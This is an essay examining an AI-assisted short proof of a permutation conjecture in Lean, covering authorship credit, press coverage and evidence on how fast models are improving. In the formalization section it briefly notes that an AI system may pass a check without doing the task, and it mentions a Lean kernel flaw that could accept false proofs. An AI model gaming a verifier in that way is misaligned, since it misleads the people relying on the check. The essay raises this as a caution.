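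Code written for one version of Lean may not work in the next, so a rebuild has to use the right version. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test of 26 Lean files on that website, two of which no longer compiled under the newest release. Verhoeff avoids this problem by fixing the versions at Lean 4.28.0 and the matching release of Mathlib. He is also adapting the code to the current version.

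A further reason to do so is that in July 2026 the developers fixed a flaw in the kernel that could make it accept a proof of a false statement, according to Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists all earlier versions as affected, including 4.28.0.

Exploiting the flaw takes a program written to make the kernel accept an invalid proof, and an honest mistake in an argument about words and swaps is very unlikely to trigger it. A mathematician can also check the written proof, which is short enough to follow line by line. But Lean's manual recommends treating AI-written code that no person has reviewed as potentially malicious, since an AI system may find a way to pass a check without doing the task.

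Lean 4.35.0 made such a recheck easy by introducing a command that checks a development again with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that the set theory used in that proof is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Verhoeff reports no check with a second kernel, but his adaptation of the proof to a current version of Lean would make this command available for it.

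## Who did what, and who is named as author

Tom Verhoeff is the sole author of the paper on the short proof, though he calls himself the "lead author" in a note at the end. In the same note, he describes what three AI systems contributed.

Verhoeff says he directed the project, made all mathematical and editorial decisions, supervised every session and is responsible for the contents. He credits Claude Opus 5.5 with the two central ideas: dividing the words into hypercubes, and linking the hypercubes in a tree by swaps that share no word. Opus 5.5 also developed the proof from these ideas and audited it. Aristotle put the hypercube proof and Stachowiak's construction into Lean. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the bridges between the two Lean packages and the Python programs that build and test the rings, and it prepared the article.

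The acknowledgements thank Anton Bakker, whose request led to the short proof, and staff of TU/e's Supercomputing Center. They also thank "the participants of the earlier development route", but don't name them or make clear whether they were people.

### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Spike-1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026. According to DeepSeek (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It uses only 8 billion of them at a time to process input and 16 billion to produce output, which keeps it cheap to run. Its test results rival those of Claude Opus 5 on coding but trail them on hard reasoning, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. That suits the job Verhoeff gave it, which was largely programming from a finished proof.

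DeepSeek also published the model's weights, which are its parameters, under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and run the model, so Verhoeff could use it on Spike-1, the university's own machine. TU/e Supercomputing Center's *Spike-1 GPU Cluster* lists four Nvidia DGX B200 units with a total of 32 graphics processors, shared by nine departments and institutes. The machine went into operation in 2025 and is in a data centre in Finland, according to *TU/e to help companies in Brabant with AI supercomputer* on Cursor, the university's news site.

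On 2 September the university opened a service on Spike-1 that gives all its researchers access to open-weight models. TU/e Supercomputing Center's *Spike-1 provides SOTA sovereign LLMs access to all TU/e researchers* (2026) gives the starting allowance as 10 million tokens of input and 1 million of output a week (a token is a word or part of a word). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not exist yet, but the center says it typically adds new open-weight models on the day they appear. Verhoeff does not say whether he used this service or ran his own copy.

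DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had at most twenty days to produce the programs, their tests, the Lean bridges and the article, because Verhoeff's paper is dated 30 September, twenty days after the model's release.

IO+ reports that the team ran the program's computations on Spike-1, but the main test run takes only seconds and needs no supercomputer. The heavy load was presumably the language model. Opus 5.5 cannot have run on Spike-1 because Anthropic does not publish its weights, so the machine sped up the checking and writing but had no direct part in finding the idea.

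In the note, Verhoeff leaves one part of the code unattributed. He attributes the bridges in the largest Lean layer to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but doesn't say who wrote the rest of that layer. Some of this remaining code may come from the long proof.

### Known parts and new ones

In his section on prior work, Verhoeff identifies predecessors for most parts of the proof, some of them from outside Lehmer's problem. John Conway, Neil Sloane and Allan Wilks wrote in 1989 about Gray codes for reflection groups, a family of groups that includes the permutations of a row. In 2018, Petr Gregor, Torsten Mütze and Jerri Nummenpalo gave a short proof of the middle levels theorem, which concerns a route through part of a hypercube.

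| Part of the short proof | Earlier source, according to Verhoeff |
|---|---|
| Pairing even and odd words by a swap in the first mixed domino | Ruskey, 1992 |
| Stutters as the tips of the spurs | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Joining two rings across a square | Stachowiak, 1992 |
| Joining many rings along a tree | Conway, Sloane and Wilks, 1989; Gregor, Mütze and Nummenpalo, 2018 |
| Rings that sweep back and forth through a hypercube | Conway, Sloane and Wilks, 1989; Verhoeff, 2017 |
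| Splitting words by their last domino or last colour | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Rings for two or more odd multiplicities | Stachowiak, 1992 |

The hypercubes are also known objects, although Verhoeff counts them as one of the two central ideas. The swaps inside the dominoes don't interfere with one another, so with three dominoes there are 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 ways to carry out some, all or none of them. These give eight different words from 010212, but only four from 010122, because exchanging the two 2s changes nothing, and only one from 001122, which stays as it is. In algebra, the set of words that such a group of operations can produce from one starting word is called an orbit. Verhoeff cites existing literature on groups built from a selection of the neighbour swaps, which are known as parabolic subgroups.

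Opus 5.5 noticed that this standard construction fits Lehmer's problem, with the stutters as the orbits of a single word. An algebraist could have written down the orbits at any time. Seeing that they solve half the problem is a real discovery, though a different kind from inventing a new object.

The first new component Verhoeff lists is the linking tree. He knows of no earlier proof that the hypercubes of every signature of even length can be linked in a tree by swaps that share no word, nor of the claim about free words that makes the induction work. This lemma seems the most original part of the proof, because rings through hypercubes and joins along a tree were already available.

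The all-even proof as a whole is new, and so is the use of shifted stutters to force a usable step when one multiplicity is odd. Verhoeff also lists as new the proof's use of Stachowiak's theorem without a finite certificate for those blocks.

The authorship note credits two ideas to Opus 5.5, and the forcing method isn't one of them. Opus 5.5 probably came up with it too, because Verhoeff writes that the model developed its first lead into both theorems. But that development took several rounds of supervised work, and in the paper Verhoeff doesn't trace the method to a particular round.

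Humans contributed more than a list of who proved what would suggest. Verhoeff's 2017 article supplied the exact statement to prove, the words to leave out, a ring construction for hypercubes and the idea of splitting by the last domino. Stachowiak supplied the joining device and every ring with two or more odd multiplicities. But these ideas had been in print for nine years or more, and neither Verhoeff nor Opperman had combined them this way. As far as one can tell from Verhoeff's account, the model supplied the missing insight and the hardest new lemma.

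### In what sense the proof was autonomous

Verhoeff told IO+ he had developed the long proof in close collaboration with AI, while "the shorter proof was produced autonomously". This seems at first to contradict his paper, where he says he supervised every session and made all the mathematical decisions.

They are consistent if "autonomously" refers to where the ideas came from. By Verhoeff's account, nobody told Opus 5.5 to look at hypercubes, and it did not start from the long proof. It chose the representation, identified what the stutters were in that representation, and tried the idea on small signatures. The later multi-agent rounds covered most of what a mathematician does to turn an idea into a proof. Verhoeff is also a good witness on this point because he had spent decades on the problem and half a year on the long proof, yet he credited AI with the central ideas of a paper that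 names only him as author.

The first argument against the word is that Opus 5.5 helped prove the conjecture as Verhoeff had reformulated it in 2017, not just Lehmer's looser original. The reformulation contains a strong hint, since its definition of a stutter already divides a word into pairs of positions. The September assignment contained another, a request for untried representations, which steered the model away from splitting by last colour.

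Supervision is harder to assess. Someone who only reads along and approves the next round leaves the model's autonomy largely intact, while someone who points out that a lemma fails, or suggests which words to keep free, has contributed to the proof. Verhoeff's phrase "made all mathematical and editorial decisions" could describe either. His published text does not meet the stricter standard of GPT-5.4 Pro's unedited proof for Knuth's problem about cycles, because the project derived its own proof again in the paper's notation.

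So the word is fair for the discovery of the hypercube idea and plausible, though less certain, for the first complete proof. It would be wrong for the paper, and Verhoeff doesn't use it that way. These limits don't make the model's part small, because a human mathematician who answers a colleague's well-posed question, after being advised to try something different, still gets full credit for the answer.

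### Why only Verhoeff's name is on the paper

In mathematics, a person who had found both central ideas and worked out the proof would normally be an author of the paper, perhaps the only one. Verhoeff's decision to sign alone therefore needs a reason other than how much the AI contributed.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) gives the usual reason an AI system can't be an author, which is that nobody can hold it morally responsible for what it contributed. Pennock adds that people who use such systems must oversee them, disclose what the systems did and answer questions about the result. Verhoeff oversaw the AI he used, disclosed what it did in his note and accepted responsibility for answering questions.

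Much of the profession backs this view. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) states that "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". The International Mathematical Union and the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society have endorsed the declaration, and by late November it had 4,445 signatures. Jim Portegies of TU/e, Verhoeff's university, convened the group that wrote it.

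Verhoeff follows most of the declaration's advice to individual mathematicians. He discloses the tools, takes responsibility for correctness, provides a formal proof and traces the ideas to earlier work. Tracing the ideas matters because, according to the declaration, AI models often fail to cite the work they draw on. The declaration also recommends a section on computing resources, but Verhoeff only names the supercomputer and gives no figures for the amount of computing or its cost.

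Verhoeff's paper fits the Leiden Declaration less well on credit. The declaration expects authors to take both credit for discovering a result and responsibility for it. Verhoeff bears the responsibility, but he says openly that Opus 5.5 made the discovery. Read literally, the declaration forbids giving any credit to an automated system. But it also asks authors to be transparent about their tools, and being honest about this proof means saying that a model found the main ideas. The sensible reading is that the rule concerns authorship and allows such statements.

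Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that several mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The post defends the declaration's position as a political statement and concedes that it doesn't follow from the concept of an author. That seems right, so whether an AI system should be named as an author depends on what authorship is for.

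Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. If Anthropic's staff had obtained this proof from Opus 5.5 and written it up themselves, Claude might have been named as the author instead of Verhoeff.

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, argues that an outside researcher who solves a problem with a released model does not have to add OpenAI as a co-author, even if a single prompt was enough. OpenAI had named itself as author of a result it announced in May, but that result came from an internal model. Once a model is released, the blog argues, it is a tool, and the researcher need only disclose its role. Opus 5.5 was publicly available, so by this rule neither Claude nor Anthropic belongs on the title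 page of Verhoeff's paper.

The rule is practical, but it makes authorship depend on who has access to the model. The same proof would have either a company or a customer as its author, depending on when it was produced.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a harsher way to judge the human contribution. This method subtracts everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, including work a person did by hand, and credits only indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it decisively or taking responsibility. Verhoeff would keep credit for his 2017 reformulation and for taking responsibility for the paper. He would lose credit for the short proof, and probably for most of the half year spent on the long one, since a standard model has now replaced it. Applied strictly, this method would devalue a great deal of earlier mathematics as each new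 model appears, so it works better for judging new papers than past effort.

A more modest argument for Verhoeff's choice is that a paper needs someone to answer for it. After OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers on 6 October, Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported that the company had already withdrawn three of them over a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vaguely written to verify. Verhoeff, by contrast, has worked on his problem for years, can explain each step and has put his reputation behind the text. This is close to what Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to be valued for. They expect the profession to turn from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records towards understanding, judgment and communication.

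In January 2023 arXiv, where Verhoeff posted the paper, told authors not to list generative AI tools as authors and to report any significant use of them. If that policy still applied in the autumn of 2026, he could not have listed Claude as an author there.

### What session logs would add

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. The essay opens with its own disclosure, which names the model (GPT-5.6 Sol), lists its tasks, down to finding words from their definitions, and states that a human did all the writing. Verhoeff's note is informative about the large roles but less exact about specific tasks and who wrote the text. It assigns "the preparation of this article" to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which could mean typesetting or drafting most of the prose.

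The transcripts of the sessions with Opus 5.5 would answer more important questions. The first prompt would show whether Bakker or Verhoeff made the request, and whether the model received notes on failed attempts, the 2017 article or Stachowiak's theorem. Other people could also give the model the same prompt and see how often it finds the hypercubes. They can't tell from a single success whether the model can produce the proof reliably or got lucky.

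Logs of the later sessions would show how the idea became a proof. Links between hypercubes can first conflict in rows of eight objects, so success on shorter rows could not have revealed the problem that the linking lemma solves. Some person or agent had to notice it, and also had to notice that a descent stitch needs a rule about which colour moves, because the wrong choice already causes trouble for the six dancers. If the model found and repaired these problems itself, the case for calling the proof autonomous is much stronger. If Verhoeff pointed them out, he has a better claim to the mathematics than he makes in his note. The logs would also record the abandoned approaches, the number of agents and the computing time, none of which the paper reports.

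Some of these records may not exist. To protect researchers' ideas, TU/e Supercomputing Center does not save prompts or answers to disk for the models it hosts on Spike-1, and it deletes all data on the machine when a user's access period ends. If Verhoeff used the hosted service, only his own copies could document the work of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The sessions with Opus 5.5, which matter most for the question of credit, ran elsewhere. Verhoeff's paper comes with programs, Lean code and the scripts that draw its decorative braid, but he mentions no transcripts.

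## How TU/e and Omroep Brabant reported the result

TU/e announced the proof on 8 October 2026 in a Dutch press release, *Deze wiskundige werkte jarenlang aan een probleem en zag AI uitgroeien van assistent tot grootmeester* ("This mathematician worked on a problem for years and saw AI grow from assistant to grandmaster"). Omroep Brabant published its article at 17:33 the same day. IO+ followed on 9 October with versions in Dutch and English. On 11 October, the Dutch website Beste-ID published a one-minute summary, *AI in de wiskunde* (Baijens, 2026). Neither the university's news site Cursor nor any national outlet appears to have covered the proof.

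### One source behind all the reports

All three reports are based on the press release. IO+ and Baijens share whole paragraphs word for word. Omroep Brabant rewrote the text but credits the university, and the one sentence it quotes from Verhoeff also appears in the other two reports.

The reports quote only Verhoeff. An independent mathematician could have told readers how hard the open cases were and how surprising the hypercube idea is, though they could have added little about whether the proof is correct, since Lean had checked it. Frank Ruskey and Torsten Mütze, who have both published on routes of this kind, would have been obvious people to ask.

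IO+ changed "assistant" to "servant" in the headline, although Verhoeff calls Opus 4.7 an assistant in the same article. Baijens introduces Verhoeff as a professor of mathematics, a title the other reports don't give him.

Baijens's cuts also changed the meaning of one quotation. In IO+, Verhoeff says the same request had produced nothing useful in March, then comments that "this shows" how fast the models are improving. Baijens leaves out the March attempt, so "this" appears to refer to the drop in Lean code from 100,000 lines to 35,000. A model succeeding where an earlier attempt failed is some evidence of progress, but a shorter formal proof is much weaker evidence, because it may only mean that someone found a better approach.

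### What Omroep Brabant kept, cut and added

Omroep Brabant kept the references to the dancers, the page and line counts, the three AI systems and the supercomputer, as well as Verhoeff's views on teaching and OpenAI.

Omroep Brabant reports that a model had "two new ideas" but leaves out what they were. IO+ explains in one sentence that the ideas were to divide the arrangements into blocks and then connect the blocks.

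It also cut Verhoeff's description of the cycle of AI output, human checking and new questions. Its article goes straight from the ideas that Opus 5.5 produced within a few hours to a finished proof of fewer than 30 pages. A reader could easily conclude that the whole proof took an afternoon, but the work from the new assignment to the manuscript took up to thirty days.

Omroep Brabant usefully adds a link to the paper and an explanation that a preprint has not yet had an official review. It describes Lehmer's detours only as "a few small detours", while IO+ and Baijens wrongly call them "predetermined".

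Even "a few" is accurate only for short rows. The six dancers need six detours, but twenty dancers in five colours, four of each, need 10!/2⁵ = 113,400, though that is still only one for every 2.7 million arrangements.

### The news reports compared with the paper

| Point | News reports | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the long proof | About 150 pages | Almost 200 pages |
| Lean code for the short proof | About 35,000 lines | About 37,700 lines |
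| Time spent working with AI | "The past year" (IO+) | March to September |
| Author of the Lean code | Aristotle | Aristotle for two packages, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the bridges between them |
| Person who put the question to Opus 5.5 | Verhoeff | Anton Bakker |
| Assignment | Start afresh | Find a short and elegant proof, study failure patterns, survey untried representations |
| Earlier solutions mentioned | Two colours (Verhoeff, 2017) | Also two or more odd multiplicities (Stachowiak, 1992) |

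The difference in Lean code is small enough that it could come from rounding or a slightly different count. The two page counts are too far apart for rounding, but they may describe different drafts, since Verhoeff writes that the proof was "then" almost 200 pages. Outsiders can't settle this without the unpublished text. By either count, the new article is at most a fifth as long.

Page counts are a crude measure here. "Fewer than 30 pages" covers the whole article, including its introduction and appendices. The new argument takes up only about a dozen of those pages, but it also relies on Stachowiak's theorem, from a separate eight-page article.

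The Lean code shrank less than the text, to a little over a third of its former length. One likely reason is that the code includes material the article can cite or take for granted, such as the proof of Stachowiak's theorem and a large supporting library.

"The past year" is roughly twice as long as Verhoeff spent working with AI on the problem. Baijens changed it to "in 2026", which fits the paper better.

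TU/e and Omroep Brabant credit Aristotle with all the Lean code, although its two packages have about 19,100 lines, roughly half the total. This simplification matters little to the story, and Verhoeff makes it too in his acknowledgements, where he thanks Harmonic for the system "that produced the Lean formalization". Only his more detailed authorship note mentions the bridges by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

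Leaving out Bakker matters more. The news reports describe a mathematician who decides to try a new model on a long-standing problem, which attributes one of the project's most valuable human decisions to the wrong person. It was Bakker who asked for this, when a complete proof already existed and the project could have stopped.

The news reports differ most from the paper in how they describe the assignment. According to IO+'s Dutch text, Verhoeff gave the model "only" the challenge of solving the problem from scratch. Verhoeff also writes "from scratch" in his acknowledgements, but TU/e's account leaves out the longer assignment he describes elsewhere in the paper. Readers may conclude that stating the open problem was enough. Anyone hoping to repeat the success on another problem would want to know that the assignment also included instructions to study failures and look for untried representations.

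The reports also make the open problem look bigger than it was. They go from Lehmer in 1965 to Verhoeff's two-colour result in 2017 and then to the general case in 2026, without mentioning Stachowiak. His 1992 theorem would already have guaranteed a route if three of the six dancers wore green, two blue and one yellow. The short proof also uses that theorem, so the reports leave out a human contribution that the result depends on.

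IO+ also overstates the result by reporting that the required cycle exists for "all sorts of different quantities". Two dancers in green, one in blue and one in yellow can show all twelve arrangements, but they can't return to the first with one more swap. Omroep Brabant avoids this error by asking only whether every arrangement can appear.

### Rethinking how mathematics is taught

Verhoeff told IO+ that AI is changing mathematics far more profoundly than calculators did in the 1970s or computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas, did in the 1980s. He believes TU/e and other universities must rethink teaching and research, and warns that they "cannot afford to simply let things take their course". Omroep Brabant covered these views under a separate subheading, "Far-reaching for education".

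The comparison is reasonable. People used calculators for arithmetic and computer algebra for much of the work with formulas, but they still had to search for proofs themselves. In Verhoeff's project, a model found the central ideas of the proof.

This concerns teaching because TU/e students had worked on the problem for their degrees, E. J. van Duijnhoven in a bachelor's project in 2013 and Max Opperman in a master's thesis in 2024. Opperman set out to prove the whole conjecture, and less than two years later a publicly available model found the ideas for a complete proof within hours. A university that sets such projects now has to decide what students should learn from them and how examiners can tell which part is the student's own work. None of the reports includes a concrete proposal from Verhoeff.

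### OpenAI's release in the same week

On 6 October, two days before the press release, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company also published Lean versions of many proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results.

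*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. By OpenAI's own classification, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. IO+ reports that Lehmer's conjecture was not among them.

IO+ and Baijens both contrast this release with Verhoeff, who worked closely with AI on one problem. That describes the long proof well. The short proof began much more like OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Opus 5.5 found the short proof's core ideas in only a few hours. The bigger difference is that Verhoeff's project then spent weeks checking one proof, deriving it again and tracing its ideas to earlier work.

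Verhoeff told IO+ that "virtually nothing" on OpenAI's list seemed familiar to him. He called the list "truly esoteric" and questioned how so many results advance mathematics. He had also heard that the papers were not very accessible.

Omroep Brabant turned this into the stronger claim that even mathematicians hardly know these problems. That is wrong, and Verhoeff had spoken only for himself. Gasarch (2026) discusses several famous ones in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. One is how many colours are needed to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four, using a network of 1,581 points, and now OpenAI's model has ruled out five.

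The model proved that any valid colouring with five colours would lead to one with a regularity called weak measurability, and that no valid five-colour colouring has this property. Gasarch had expected the model to find a larger network by clever searching.

Gasarch was even more impressed by the proof of the Erdős–Turán conjecture. According to the conjecture, if the reciprocals of a set of positive whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Before October, mathematicians had proved this only for sequences of three numbers. Lean has checked both this result and the colouring result.

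Both problems belong to combinatorics, Verhoeff's own field, and the colouring problem is as easy to explain as the dancer problem, so his verdict was too harsh. But he gave it within two days of the release, and few mathematicians would recognize most of 372 problems from across mathematics.

His complaint about the writing is better supported. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics told Quanta Magazine that a paper on a three-dimensional tile has some new ideas but is "unnecessarily difficult to read", and he suspects this is typical of the collection. OpenAI has promised better citations and explanations in future releases.

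Mathematicians disagree about what the release adds to their subject. Jeremy Avigad, who directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that it clearly includes "major advances". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data for now. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has more than 800 members, described the release as "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and called for a boycott of OpenAI.

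The release also reached the Dutch national media. NPO Radio 1's *Robbert Dijkgraaf over wiskundige AI-doorbraak* reported that some scientists appeared in tears on social media, and that Robbert Dijkgraaf, president of the International Science Council, did not find that reaction excessive. In November, *Wiskunde op zijn kop door AI* (2026), a piece by the Dutch higher-education press agency in Vox magazine, described an "existential crisis" in mathematics. Its more hopeful headline suggested that the world may soon need more mathematicians.

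## What the repeated attempts show about the models

Verhoeff tried a succession of AI models on one problem, which resembles an informal experiment. In IO+'s English article, he concludes that the mathematical abilities of AI models are advancing "at a remarkable pace". The Dutch version uses the stronger phrase "in razend tempo", which is closer to "at breakneck speed".

One success is enough to support Verhoeff's view that AI is changing mathematics more deeply than calculators and computer algebra did. But supporting a claim about pace requires comparing models, and he has little evidence for that comparison.

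### What he observed

| Time | Model | Verhoeff's report |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Very basic mistakes |
| March 2026 | Not named | Nothing useful when asked for a proof from scratch |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Mature understanding, works as an advanced assistant |
| Spring to September 2026 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 | Slow progress, ending in the long proof |
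| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | The central ideas of the short proof within hours |

Verhoeff's reports describe different things, although together they seem to show a steady rise. In December he commented on errors, in tasks he doesn't describe, and in May on how well a model could discuss and assist. Only the March and September reports concern the same outcome, a complete proof from scratch, so the comparison rests on two attempts. He doesn't report asking any of the models in between for such a proof.

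The change from December to May is also a change of company, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The impression a model makes in conversation is also a subjective measure. In *AI in math* (Vels, 2026), Jim Portegies, Verhoeff's colleague at TU/e, warns that an AI-generated proof can look flawless and still be completely wrong.

All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* dates the general release of Opus 4.7 to 16 April, so the model that failed in March was probably an older one, unless Verhoeff had early access.

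The September date is firmer. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Verhoeff's paper is dated 30 September. Unless he or Bakker had early access, everything that depended on the new model took at most eight days: finding the idea, developing it into two theorems, checking it and writing the article. Work on the Lean version of Stachowiak's theorem could have started earlier, because it doesn't depend on the new idea.

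### How little two attempts can show

A failure by the March model followed by a success by Opus 5.5 is, by itself, almost no evidence that the models improved. Suppose the two models were equally good, each with the same chance *p* of finding a proof in one attempt. The chance of a failure followed by a success would then be (1 − *p*) · *p*, which can be as high as one in four. If exactly one of the two attempts succeeded, it would be the later one half the time.

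The case also reached the public because it succeeded. When a mathematician gives a favourite problem to a new model and gets nothing back, the public usually doesn't hear about it. The number of problems tried is known for OpenAI's October collection, but nobody knows how many problems people gave to Opus 5.5 in its first weeks, or how many it solved.

### What changed besides the model

Between March and September the assignment changed along with the model. Verhoeff's account fills only some cells of the table one would want:

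| Model | Plain request for a proof | September assignment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 model | Nothing useful | No report |
| Fable 5.1 | No report | No report |
| Opus 5.5 | Perhaps Bakker's request | Short proof |

Bakker's request may have been a separate prompt. The comparison with March is much fairer if Opus 5.5 found the proof from that request alone, but if it needed the longer assignment, the assignment partly explains its success.

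The new assignment explains especially well why the models used in the summer missed the hypercubes. They were helping with a proof that divided words into blocks by their last colours, and finding the next join between two blocks gives little reason to reconsider the blocks. The assignment explains the failure in March less well, because the March request also left the choice of method open, as far as Verhoeff describes it.

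Knowing which approaches had failed could also have helped. The model may have received notes on them, or Verhoeff and Bakker may have used that knowledge to decide what to ask for.

Using several agents could make a large difference because it allows more attempts. If a single attempt has a 10% chance of finding the key idea, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of finding it at least once. Agents that check one another's work can also fix gaps that a single attempt would have left in a proof. In the section on how the proof came about, Verhoeff places the multi-agent rounds after the discovery of the hypercubes, which would mean that they did not lead to the discovery. But in the acknowledgements he writes that Opus 5.5 "found and developed" the proof in a multi-agent effort, so several agents may have been involved from the start.

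Computing tools may also have helped. Opus 5.5 tried its idea on small signatures, which is far easier for a model that can write and run programs, and Verhoeff doesn't say whether the March model could do that. Cost may also have mattered. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, so the same budget buys about two-thirds more work.

Some differences between the two attempts can't explain much. Spike-1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sped up the programming and checking, but the idea came from elsewhere. Bakker made the request instead of Verhoeff, but that probably matters only through the words he chose. The 2017 reformulation, Stachowiak's theorem and Opperman's thesis were all available in March, so they were available for both attempts. Opus 5.5 probably didn't reproduce the short proof from its training data either, since Verhoeff knows of no earlier proof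 like it and the unpublished long proof used a different method.

### Scores on the same questions

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, provide some of the control that Verhoeff's experience lacks, because every model gets the same questions. One of the hardest in mathematics is FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI. Its problems have definite answers that a program can check, and tier 4 is the most difficult group. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives these results for version 2 of that tier:

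| Model | Score on tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (early 2026) | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% |
| Fable 5 | 88% |

Epoch AI ran all the models in its standard software, each at its highest reasoning setting, so the differences in score can't come from a better assignment or a more experienced user. Within months, Anthropic's best public model went from solving almost none of these problems to solving nearly all of them.

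Results from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils that requires complete written proofs, support the same conclusion. On the 2026 papers, Opus 4.7 scored 69.3% and Opus 4.8, released six weeks later, scored 96.7%, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). The competition began on 21 March, after the cutoff for Opus 4.8's training data, so the model can't have learned the solutions in training.

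These scores support Verhoeff's conclusion much better than his own two attempts do. They cover the months in which he worked on the problem and show a very large improvement. Opus 4.5's score also fits his low opinion of the December models, although GPT-5.2, from another company, may have done better.

In the same weeks as the failure in March, however, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro made the decisive contributions to another open problem from Knuth's book, so the failure doesn't represent everything the models of that time could do. Lehmer's problem was evidently harder for them, or the request was less suitable.

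### The last step before the breakthrough

The benchmark gains are consistent with the overall progress from March to September, but they don't explain the breakthrough well. Fable 5 already scored 88% on tier 4, yet Verhoeff used it without finding the short proof. The difference between the models he had in the summer and Opus 5.5 still needs explaining.

Anthropic's own descriptions make that difference look modest. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. In its technical report on the model, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, it describes better mathematical reasoning than in Opus 4.8 but rates the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports improved "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". Opus 5.5 came three weeks later. Its *System Card* (2026) lists mathematical reasoning among the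 gains over Opus 5, and Anthropic says there that the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. The release announcement puts it at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work".

Verhoeff already had a model of roughly the same general strength for the first three weeks of September, but it did not give him the short proof. He was finishing the long proof at the time and, as far as he reports, nobody asked the model for a short one.

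The explanation that Opus 5.5 was simply better could still be right. "Most work" includes a lot of programming and office work, and a model could be level there but well ahead in research mathematics. FrontierMath can't settle this, because a model that already scores 88% has little room to improve. Its problems also have answers that a program can check, and finding such an answer is a different task from finding a construction that works for infinitely many signatures.

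Still, the large, well-measured improvement in models since the winter probably explains most of the contrast with March. The new assignment is the more plausible explanation for the contrast with the summer. Fable 5.1 might well have found the hypercubes too if someone had asked it to look for a new representation.

Verhoeff's statement about pace is right, but his own project is weak evidence for it. Larger results from the same month support it better. *AI en wiskunde* (Baijens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

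### A mathematician who kept the lead

Baijens's article is about Walter van Suijlekom, a mathematician at Radboud University in Nijmegen, who used AI differently. Two years earlier he had developed a tool for studying spectral truncations, which, roughly speaking, describe the geometry of a space at a finite resolution. He wanted to test it on some examples but lacked the time and didn't know the literature in all the relevant fields well enough.

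He therefore asked an AI system only to search those fields for results that might help. It combined known results into arguments, which he had to check carefully because they often skipped over difficulties. He worked through one of them, added some input of his own, and found that it held. He did the final working by hand and wrote the paper himself.

Afterwards he successfully used AI on another example, and he says it went "insanely fast". He could tell the system which result to take from which paper and what to combine it with.

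Repeated attempts can also mislead because the user learns from one to the next. After one worked example, Van Suijlekom knew what to ask for, and he attributes the speed to his precise instructions. Baijens doesn't mention a change of model. Verhoeff, too, had half a year of practice with AI by September, so some of the progress he saw in the models may have been his own progress in using them. Van Suijlekom's experience can't show what the system would have managed unaided, because he did not give it the whole task.

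### A test that would separate the causes

To isolate the model's contribution, one would have to run the combinations of model and prompt missing from the table above. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would each receive both the plain request and the September assignment, word for word. Every run would start with the same files, such as the 2017 article and Stachowiak's paper, and have the same programming tools, number of agents and computing budget. Nobody would answer questions or give hints during a run.

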